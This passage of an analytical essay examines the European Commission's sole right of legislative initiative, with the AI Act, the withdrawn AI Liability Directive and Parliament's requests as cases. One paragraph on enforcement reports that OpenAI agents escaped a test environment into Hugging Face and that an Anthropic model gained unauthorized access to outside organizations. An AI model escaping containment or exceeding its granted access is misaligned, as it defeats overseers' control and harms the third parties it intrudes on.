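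This is true of the number of bills, as the Dutch and French figures show, but it is less convincing as a claim about power. A French or German legislator whose government refuses to act can still introduce a text and force colleagues to take a position on it. A national government also usually depends on a majority in parliament, which can press it for a bill and may be able to replace it. Duff himself notes that the EU has no single parliamentary government of this kind. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast, and it is unlikely to do so over one missing proposal.

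### Why a high adoption rate does not prove power

The share of the Commission's proposals that become law is a poor measure of its influence. Lawmakers might adopt nearly all of them because they cannot get anything better, which would make the Commission very powerful, or because the Commission proposes only what they already want, which would give it no real influence.

Political scientists call the second mechanism anticipated reactions. Before drafting a law, the Commission talks to governments and members of Parliament, and it can drop ideas that have no chance of passing. The statistics don't count those ideas as failures. If officials consider 20 ideas, abandon ten because governments object, and get nine of the other ten adopted, their success rate is 90 percent, even though fewer than half of their original ideas were adopted.

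Many proposals also originate outside the Commission. The Commission proposed the law on loans to countries outside the EU at Parliament's request, although it took eight years to do so. When Ursula von der Leyen presented her program as Commission president in 2019, she said she had drawn on discussions with Parliament's political groups and on the Strategic Agenda of the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet. If the Commission proposes what these leaders asked for and they adopt it, their agreement is little evidence of the Commission's power over them.

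The political scientists Amy Kreppel and Buket Oztas raise the problem in the titles of two articles, *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?* (2017) and *Power or Luck?* (2022). Luck here means getting what you want because others happen to want the same thing. The later article argues that the Commission's agenda-setting power and its independent influence on policy are both limited.

A count of adopted proposals also doesn't measure how much they changed before adoption. If the Commission proposes yearly audits and Parliament and the Council replace them with a voluntary code, the proposal still counts as a success. And a routine update of a technical annex counts the same as a law that reorganizes an industry.

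Failures are just as hard to interpret. A failed proposal may mean that the Commission misjudged what lawmakers would accept. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge called the Commission an "imperfect agenda-setter" in the title of their 2017 paper on why proposals fail. But an ambitious proposer may lose fairly often and still do well, as Oregon's school boards did.

A better measure would compare, for each disputed issue, what the Commission wanted, what a majority of lawmakers wanted, what rule was in force before, and what the final law contained. If the law ended up close to the Commission's position and far from the majority's, the Commission probably had power. If the Commission and the majority wanted much the same thing, the result can't show whether the Commission had power.

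The record of the dispute over foreign loans is unusually complete. The Commission wanted to approve the loans itself, while Parliament and the Council wanted to pass a law for each one, as they had always done. After the Commission withdrew its proposal, they continued to do so. The Commission had stopped a text that both lawmaking bodies supported, but it had not gained the power to approve loans. Lawmakers lost the other parts of the proposal, such as common conditions and clearer rules on which countries were eligible. This case suggests that the power to withdraw a proposal is more useful for blocking a law than for obtaining one.

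The same approach can't reveal the laws that the Commission never proposes, because they have no draft or final text. Studying them requires an independent list of what people wanted. Parliament's Article 225 requests are an imperfect list of this kind. They leave out any idea that could not win an absolute majority or that members thought hopeless, but they record an elected body's demands in some detail, with dates.

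### The record of Parliament's requests

In a 2019 study for Parliament's research service that Best cites, Milan Remáč counted 26 requests between 2010 and 2019. The Commission followed up eight of them, or 31 percent, with a proposal that at least partly met the request. Parliament was not satisfied with this.

In July 2019 von der Leyen promised Parliament that she would do better and respond to such requests "with a legislative act", as long as this respected the principles of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making. Subsidiarity means that the EU should act only where its member states cannot do as well on their own. The Commission could still cite any of these principles to refuse a request.

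Parliament used its right more often after that. Duff counts 25 requests from 2019 to 2024, roughly twice as many per year as before. He thinks the system "works fairly well" and that the Commission is able and willing to fit a version of Parliament's idea into its program.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to. They cover different years, and von der Leyen's promise came in between. They also use different standards. Remáč counted proposals, whereas Duff gives an overall judgment and no success rate for the later period. "A version" of an idea can be much weaker than the original. Someone who counts every polite reply or planned review as follow-up will also find more success than someone who counts only draft laws.

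Even a perfect count would not measure Parliament's influence. The Commission may have been planning a law before Parliament asked for it, in which case the request changed little. Or it may have started work before Parliament voted because it expected a request. Telling these apart would require comparing the content of the request with the Commission's earlier plans and the eventual proposal, case by case.

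### Parliament's demand for its own right

In 2022 Parliament voted 420 to 117 to demand its own right of initiative. To grant it in full, the member states would have to change the treaties, which they must all agree to do.

Best notes that Parliament has had a department since 2012 that studies the costs and benefits of possible EU laws, and that Parliament has become better than the Council at backing up its amendments with analysis. But he doubts that Parliament could or should build a second drafting service as rigorous as the Commission's. Most national bills come from ministries, no matter who first thought of them, and he expects the Commission would still do much of the drafting. On this view, the dispute is about whether the Commission's independence should sometimes oblige it to give neutral technical help with laws it did not choose.

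That would be a smaller reform than a full right of initiative, but the Commission could no longer keep an issue off the agenda. Parliament could require a draft, and the Commission's experts would write it. But officials who oppose a law may not draft it well.

Parliament's attempt to set rules for its inquiries shows that a right to propose is not enough to get rules adopted. Parliament alone may propose these rules, but it needs the consent of both the Council and the Commission to adopt them. When it put forward a draft regulation in 2014, the other two raised legal and institutional objections and refused to negotiate on that basis. In 2018 the member in charge, Ramón Jáuregui Atondo, complained that they were obliged only to give or withhold their consent, not to negotiate with Parliament. In March 2026 Parliament was still calling the regulation "long overdue".

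Unlike Oregon's voters, the Council and the Commission could easily accept keeping the existing rules on inquiries. A general right of initiative would probably work better than this arrangement, because in the ordinary procedure the Council can amend a text as well as reject it. But Parliament would still need a qualified majority in the Council, and governments that did not want a law could choose not to act on the draft.

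### The Framework Agreement of 2026

Without a treaty change, Parliament has tried to make it harder for the Commission to refuse its requests. The two institutions renegotiated the 2010 agreement that governs their relations. Parliament approved the new version on 11 March 2026 by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*. Von der Leyen and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, signed it on 28 April, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026).

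Under the text that the European Parliament (2026) approved, an Article 225 request now goes through these steps:

1. Parliament tells the Commission that it intends to draft a request, and the responsible committee invites the Commission to discuss the draft.
2. The final request comes with a report on why the EU should act, which also considers the expected burden and the cost. The committee may ask the Commission for technical advice.
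3. The Commission replies within three months in a formal communication on what it intends to do. Parliament may ask it to explain itself in the chamber or in committee.
4. The Commission presents a proposal within a year or puts it into the next year's work program. If it does not, it gives detailed reasons and, where appropriate, an analysis of alternatives.

The first sentence of the fourth step appears to create a duty to propose, but the second sentence removes it. The three-month reply and the one-year target were already in the 2010 agreement, according to Parltrack, a database on Parliament's work. The Commission was therefore working under the same timetable during most of the years in which it followed up only eight of 26 requests.

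The new agreement mostly adds contact and explanation. It confirms that Parliament can ask the Commission to amend or repeal an existing law as well as to propose a new one. Parliament can also get the Commission's technical help with pilot projects (small trial schemes in the EU budget) that are linked to a request. Sven Simon, who negotiated for Parliament, said that it should now use its "de facto right of initiative". He also conceded that the agreement did not fix the shortcomings of the treaties. An agreement between two institutions cannot change the powers that the treaties give them.

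The agreement also requires the Commission to explain in detail, and in good time, why it wants to withdraw a proposal if Parliament has already voted on it at first reading. The responsible commissioner must come to the relevant committee if members ask. Each new Commission will also review all pending proposals at the start of its term and either confirm or withdraw them, taking account of Parliament's views. These rules give Parliament a warning and a chance to object, and may produce a written record of reasons that a court could later examine. But Parliament still cannot stop the Commission from withdrawing a proposal on lawful grounds.

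The agreement also covers the Commission's choice of legal basis, which can determine who votes on a proposal. Under Article 122, the Council can adopt emergency economic measures on a Commission proposal without a vote in Parliament. Parliament has objected to the growing use of this article and has gone to court over its use for SAFE, a defence fund. The Commission has now promised to fully justify each such proposal to Parliament. A sole proposer that can choose among legal bases may therefore be able to choose which institutions vote on its proposals, at least until a court overrules the choice.

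The Council objected to much of this before the signing, in a draft letter from February 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). It rejected the idea that Parliament and the Council are on an "equal footing" in all matters, and regarded the promises on Article 122 as interference with its powers. On Article 225, it complained that Parliament would get technical help that the Council does not get for its requests under Article 241. It also doubted whether a Commission that had helped one side prepare a law could still mediate fairly between the two. The Council reserved the right to take "any appropriate actions", including going to court, if the provisions it objected to entered into force unchanged.

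The approved text still contained the wording on equal footing, the promises on Article 122 and the technical help for pilot projects, but the Council does not appear to have sued. The treaties normally allow two months to bring an action to annul an EU act, counted from its publication or from the day the applicant learned of it. DORIE's *Framework Agreement on relations between the European Parliament and the European Commission* (2026), an entry in the Commission's database of institutional documents, is dated 12 May 2026, so a direct challenge to the agreement would probably be too late now. The Council could still object to how the Commission applies it, for example if the Commission helps Parliament with a pilot project and then proposes the law the project was designed to support.

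## The EU AI Act, from Parliament's request to adopted law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. All of today's frontier models are of this kind. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models before adopting the Act three years later, and it is the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI. They could add it only because the Commission had already proposed a law on AI and did not oppose the addition.

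### From a 100-day pledge to a proposal

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days as Commission president, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2019). The new Commission took office on 1 December (EU Reporter, *A Union that strives for more*), so the deadline fell in March 2020. Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* reported rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow".

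The Commission responded with a White Paper, a discussion document, on 19 February 2020. It published its proposal on 21 April 2021, 507 days after von der Leyen took office, and nobody else could introduce a bill in the meantime. Part of the delay came from the quality control that supporters of a sole proposer value. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. The Board approved a substantially revised assessment on 21 March 2021.

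Preparatory work had begun in 2018 with a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members, chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The group included employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Zalando, as well as academics and representatives of the consumer organization BEUC and the digital-rights group Access Now. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only four of the 52 were ethicists and that industry dominated the group. He also wrote that the group had dropped its "red lines", a list of uses that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

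The Commission derived the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from this group's guidelines, so companies helped to shape the law well before it was drafted. But the Commission's proposal still banned social scoring by public authorities, one of the red lines that the group had dropped.

### What Parliament asked for, and what it got

Parliament's Article 225 request of 20 October 2020 came with a complete draft regulation. Wired-Gov's *AI rules* reports that a proposal was already expected in early 2021, so the request probably did not cause the Commission to act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) cites the request and states that the proposal takes it into account. Someone counting follow-ups would record a success, but the three texts differ a good deal. The first column below follows the committee version of 8 October, the European Parliament's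 *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which may differ in places from the text the full Parliament adopted.

| | Parliament's request, 2020 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system high-risk | Use, sector and severity of harm | Intended purpose | Intended purpose, with some exemptions |
| Who assesses high-risk systems | National authorities | Mostly the provider, except for products that already need outside checks | Mostly the provider, with the same exception |
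| Banned practices | No list | Four | Eight |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Public authorities, according to a recital | No separate duty | Public bodies and some companies |
| Rights of affected people | Redress for harm | No individual right | Complaint to an authority, and an explanation of some decisions |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | No specific duties | Two tiers of duties |

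The Commission retreated furthest from Parliament's request on outside assessment. Parliament wanted national authorities to assess every high-risk technology and certify those that passed. The full chamber kept this demand, according to *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text. The Commission let most providers of stand-alone systems do their own assessments, with an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd.

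The Commission's proposal on assessment was close to what business had asked for. The White Paper consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. More than half of those who commented on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted providers to assess their own high-risk systems and authorities to check afterwards. The Commission's stated reason was that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. Parliament and the Council could have restored outside assessment but mostly kept the Commission's version. The match with what business wanted is therefore weak evidence that business captured the Commission.

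The Commission went further on bans than Parliament had asked. Parliament's draft would have let public authorities identify people remotely for reasons of substantial public interest, but the Commission proposed to ban live identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Parliament and the Council later doubled the number of bans and restored the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which the Commission had left out of its proposal although it was in Parliament's draft.

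Errors in Parliament's draft also give some support to Best's doubts about whether Parliament should build its own drafting service. The draft's article on delegated powers refers to Article 7(3) and (4), but Article 7 has only two paragraphs and the powers are in Article 14. Another article refers to an "Article 7bis" that does not exist. Lawyers can easily fix such slips, but a proposer also needs people to check for conflicts between laws.

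### General-purpose models: exempt at first, then covered

The Commission's proposal classified a system by its intended purpose. Software that sorts job applications was high-risk because recruitment was on the list of high-risk uses. A language model was not on the list because it has no single purpose. If a small company had built recruitment software on a larger company's language model, the small company would have had to document the system and test it for bias, although the larger company held much of the necessary information. A recital, which explains a law but creates no duties, stated only that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate".

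Parliament's request had much the same gap, because it judged risk by use and sector. Both bodies could have known about such models, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and its researchers had discussed bias and misuse when they described it. But few politicians paid attention to them until ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

The Commission's proposal had left out general-purpose AI systems, and the first amendment on the subject would have expressly exempted them. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a partial compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new Article 52a stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the Act, and that putting one on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

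The Council had reversed this by the time it adopted its position on 6 December 2022. General-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would specify how the requirements applied to them through an implementing act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. ChatGPT had been released only six days before the Council adopted its position, so it cannot explain the reversal.

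Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wrote the duties into the law itself and applied them to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data for many uses, however customers used them. Developers would have to register their models and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

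### The late attempt to replace duties with self-regulation

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would initially face no penalties. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. Press reports linked their stance to the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha, both of which wanted to compete with American developers. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

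The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than the 35 percent needed to block a law under qualified majority voting. But a blocking minority must also include at least four countries, so they needed one more.

The Commission's position mattered even more because of the unanimity rule in Article 293. If the Commission had insisted on its original text, any one of the three governments could have kept duties on AI models out of the Act at first reading. Instead, the Commission circulated a compromise in November that kept binding duties and put the heavier ones on the most capable models. Lawmakers had added duties the Commission had not proposed, but they needed its help to overcome the opposition of three large countries.

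The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February 2024, including those of the three countries that had objected. Parliament voted for the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is dated 13 June. It entered into force on 1 August (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

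### The duties and the 10²⁵ threshold

The adopted Act has two tiers of duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk, which the Act ties to large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

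A model belongs to this second tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute C at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The threshold in the July FRONTIER text was ten times as high as the EU's.

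Computing power is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect measure of danger because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore treats the threshold as a presumption that can be overridden. The Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers above the threshold can argue that their model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. They must still notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Article 52 as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

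### How long it took

The table shows the completed months between the main steps. Von der Leyen's pledge is dated to 16 July 2019, when she presented her program to Parliament. Of the Act's duties, the table includes only those on general-purpose models because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

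| Counted from | Proposal | Council's final vote | Entry into force | Model duties apply (2 Aug 2025) | Commission can enforce them (2 Aug 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, July 2019 | 21 | 58 | 60 | 72 | 84 |
| Parliament's request, October 2020 | 6 | 43 | 45 | 57 | 69 |
| Proposal, April 2021 | – | 37 | 39 | 51 | 63 |

Of the 58 months between the pledge and the Council's final vote, the Commission took 21 to propose the Act and the lawmakers took 37 to amend and adopt it. In this case the sole proposer caused less delay than the amending stage, but a proposer that wanted no law could have delayed its proposal for as long as it liked.

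The model duties took less time to become law than the Act as a whole. The Council first adopted a position that included them in December 2022, and they were in force less than 20 months later. This was possible because lawmakers were already considering a proposal on AI. If the Commission had waited until 2023 to propose anything, or if Parliament and the Council had finished the Act in early 2022, lawmakers who wanted such duties would have had to ask the Commission for a new proposal. At the AI Act's pace, adopting that proposal would have taken another three years.

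### Lobbying and who moved

Companies lobbied all three institutions. *TIME* magazine reported in June 2023, using documents it had obtained from the Commission, that OpenAI had sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper in September 2022. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted responsibility to lie mainly with the companies that put a general-purpose system to a risky use. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness.

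Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academic researchers. By the group's count, about two-thirds of the meetings that members of Parliament held on AI were with corporate interests. Less is recorded about lobbying of the Council, because much of it takes place in national capitals. Meeting counts measure access, not whether anyone changed a text as a result, and companies with a product to explain may need more meetings than others do.

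The published texts are better evidence, though they don't show any concessions the Commission made before April 2021. After that date, the lawmakers changed their positions much more than the Commission did. The Council went from exempting general-purpose systems to regulating them in about a year, and three of its largest members then tried to reverse this. Parliament proposed no rules for such models in 2020 and broad duties in 2023, and finally accepted a threshold that spared most developers the heavier duties.

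Industry won self-assessment at the proposal stage and limited the reach of the duties on general-purpose models at the amendment stage, but it failed to keep those duties out of the Act. The Act's history does not support the idea that a sole proposer is easier to lobby than elected lawmakers. The Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, but it defended binding duties on them in 2023, when the three governments turned against such duties.

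### What the Commission can do alone

The Act lets the Commission change parts of it without a new law. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10²⁵ threshold, add other measures of capability, and revise the information that providers must document. It can also add uses to the high-risk list within the areas the Act already covers. It must review that list every year, according to its online guide to the Act (European Commission, 2025).

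Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the change would take effect unless one of them assembled such a majority in time, whereas an ordinary proposal changes nothing until both agree. Parliament had been ready to give up this much control from the start, as its own 2020 draft let the Commission update the high-risk list by delegated act for five years, subject to revocation.

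Unlike the regulator in the July FRONTIER text, the Commission can raise or lower its threshold, so it could exempt large developers or bring in smaller ones. The Act requires it to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

The Commission also has the final say on codes of practice, which set out in detail how a provider can meet its duties. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and a board of national representatives found the first code for general-purpose models adequate. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU by an implementing act, or write common rules itself if a code is inadequate. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes to replace binding duties. Under the Act the duties remain binding, and a provider that refuses to sign a code has to show in some other way that it meets them.

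A new ban, a new duty for frontier models, or a new area for the high-risk list would need an amending law, and only the Commission can propose one. Lawmakers could rewrite the rules on the whole subject while they were negotiating the 2021 proposal, but since adopting the Act they can again only ask the Commission to propose such changes.

### Enforcement so far

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had a staff of 36 when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

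The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). They went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned safety and others concerned copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model.

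The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

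Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. An agent that escapes during a test may be running on a model that nobody outside the company can buy. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the Act would not cover some of the most capable models in the months before their release. The Commission could not close that gap by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council could not close it without a Commission proposal.

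## AI laws the Commission withdrew or has not proposed

In October 2020, alongside the request that preceded the AI Act, Parliament asked the Commission for a law on who must compensate people harmed by AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, before either Parliament or the Council had adopted a position. In December 2025, Parliament asked for a proposal on algorithmic management. The Commission had not made one by 9 December 2026, though it planned to present a broader Quality Jobs Act on 15 December.

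### The AI Liability Directive

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the 2020 request. It called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*. This means an operator pays for the damage even if it did nothing wrong. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault.

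The Commission took 23 months to respond, and its proposal of 28 September 2022 left out strict liability. Each country would have kept its own rules on who is liable for what. The directive would only have made a case easier to prove, in two ways:

- A court could order a company to disclose technical documents about a high-risk system if the claimant showed that her claim was plausible.
- Once she had proved the rest of her case, such as fault and damage, the court would presume that the fault had caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, this applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

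Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rates a woman as a bad risk, so she cannot get a mortgage and loses the deposit on a house. She cannot see the data or the tests behind the refusal. Under the directive, she could have asked a court for the documents, and she would not have had to trace an error through the model. Such access matters because in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

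Even so, she might have lost. A recital suggested that the directive did not cover damage caused by a human's assessment when the AI system had only given advice. If a bank employee had refused the loan after looking at the score, the bank could have argued that the employee caused the harm. According to Verfassungsblog, the courts could have narrowed this exception for cases in which the human mostly followed the machine.

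### Why the Commission withdrew it

Lawmakers set the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated version in July 2024. A study for Parliament that September recommended extending it to general-purpose AI and replacing it with a regulation on all software. Voss planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

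National governments were less interested. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* that France led several countries in questioning the need for the directive. They saw conflicts with national law, an overlap with EU rules on defective products, and too few court cases to show a problem. Even countries that liked the aim found the text complex. At a meeting on 11 November, many governments saw no added value in the directive, and France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to kill it, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

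On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. According to Euronews, the Commission also indicated that it could keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the coming year. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for relations with lawmakers, said the Commission had "serious doubts" that proposals stuck for years would progress, according to Lexis+, a legal news service.

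Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive did leave most of liability law to the states, but the Commission itself chose that approach in 2022, and the rules are at least as fragmented without the directive.

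Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". According to the law firm Wiggin, he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". Some businesses had wanted the proposal withdrawn. *Updated key messages on AILD*, a paper from the insurers' federation Insurance Europe, called for withdrawal if the proposal added nothing to the AI Act and the product rules. The Commission announced its decision just after an AI summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation. Verfassungsblog accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

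The Commission made its final decision to withdraw the AI liability proposal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but an overwhelming majority of its Legal Affairs Committee declined to do so in early December, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

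### What victims can rely on now

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives people injured by defective AI products fairly good protection. It treats software as a product and makes producers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, and has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. But it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and producers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when they released the product.

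The directive does not help the woman who lost her deposit, because it excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes damage to business property and violations of personality rights, such as privacy and reputation. The AI Act may entitle her to an explanation of the decision and lets her complain to an authority, but it does not give her compensation. She depends largely on national law for that, and the rules on fault, causation and evidence differ from country to country. Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal affects victims more than businesses.

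### Was there a majority to block?

The Commission blocked a majority only if a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council would have adopted the same text. Otherwise, the directive would have failed anyway.

The directive would more likely have failed in the Council. France, Italy and Denmark together have about 30 percent of the EU's population, which is too little to block it on their own. But so many governments saw no added value in it that the three could probably have found the remaining votes.

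Parliament's support was also weaker than its 2020 request suggests. The Internal Market Committee at first voted to continue work on AI liability, but in May 2025 it called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The Legal Affairs Committee's refusal to sue is harder to interpret, since members who wanted the directive might still have expected to lose in court. But the same committee had just backed a lawsuit over the law on standard-essential patents, which the Commission had withdrawn at the same time. According to ip fray's *334-294 majority of European Parliament votes to sue Commission* (2025), that law was also stuck in the Council, though Parliament had overwhelmingly supported it.

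Some evidence suggests that the directive might have passed. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue work on it. Voss had only just started on the directive when the Commission announced its plan to withdraw it, and the Commission made its final decision seven months before Parliament was due to vote. Governments that disliked the 2022 text might also have accepted a different one, but they could not write it without the Commission's agreement or unanimity. However, France's objections would probably have applied even more strongly to a broader law. On balance, the 2022 text probably lacked a majority in the Council, but an alternative might have had one.

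Three sets of documents could settle more of this. The first is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which contains the member states' written comments. A researcher could separate the countries that wanted no directive from those that wanted a different one, and add up each group's population. The second is any correspondence about the Commission's offer not to withdraw the proposal. If Parliament and the Council had both committed to working on it and the Commission withdrew it anyway, that would be strong evidence that the Commission was blocking it. The third is the Commission's internal record of the decision, including its contacts with companies and foreign governments. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that Wölken, a Social Democrat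 in Parliament, announced legal action over the Commission's lack of transparency in July 2025, after asking several times for official documents.

### AI in the management of workers

In July 2025 all the political groups on Parliament's employment committee supported rules on algorithmic management, and the report before them asked for a draft directive, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. Before the final vote, the center-right European People's Party won an amendment that removed the word "legislative". Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* concluded that this weakened the text. A "proposal" could also be a recommendation or a set of guidelines.

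The rest of the resolution still reads like a request for a law. It relies on Article 225 and names a treaty article that allows the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions by directive. It also asks for bans, which guidelines cannot impose. *Towards a quality jobs act*, a later paper by Pape for Parliament's own research service, describes the resolution as a call for a directive. But the resolution's annex sets out what should happen "if" the Commission submits a proposal, so the Commission could choose whether to read the resolution as a request for a law.

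The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, within its three-month deadline, but did not commit itself. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes the Commission repeating its promise "to respond with a legislative act", subject to the usual principles and "pending the conclusions" of its talks with unions and employers. The Commission wanted to concentrate on enforcing and clarifying existing law, and to add targeted measures "where necessary". A source in Parliament called this "real doublespeak".

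The Commission had a legal reason to wait. Before proposing a law on working conditions, it must consult unions and employers twice, and they may decide to negotiate their own agreement. In the first round, in December 2025 and January 2026, 12 unions and 22 employers' organizations replied. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

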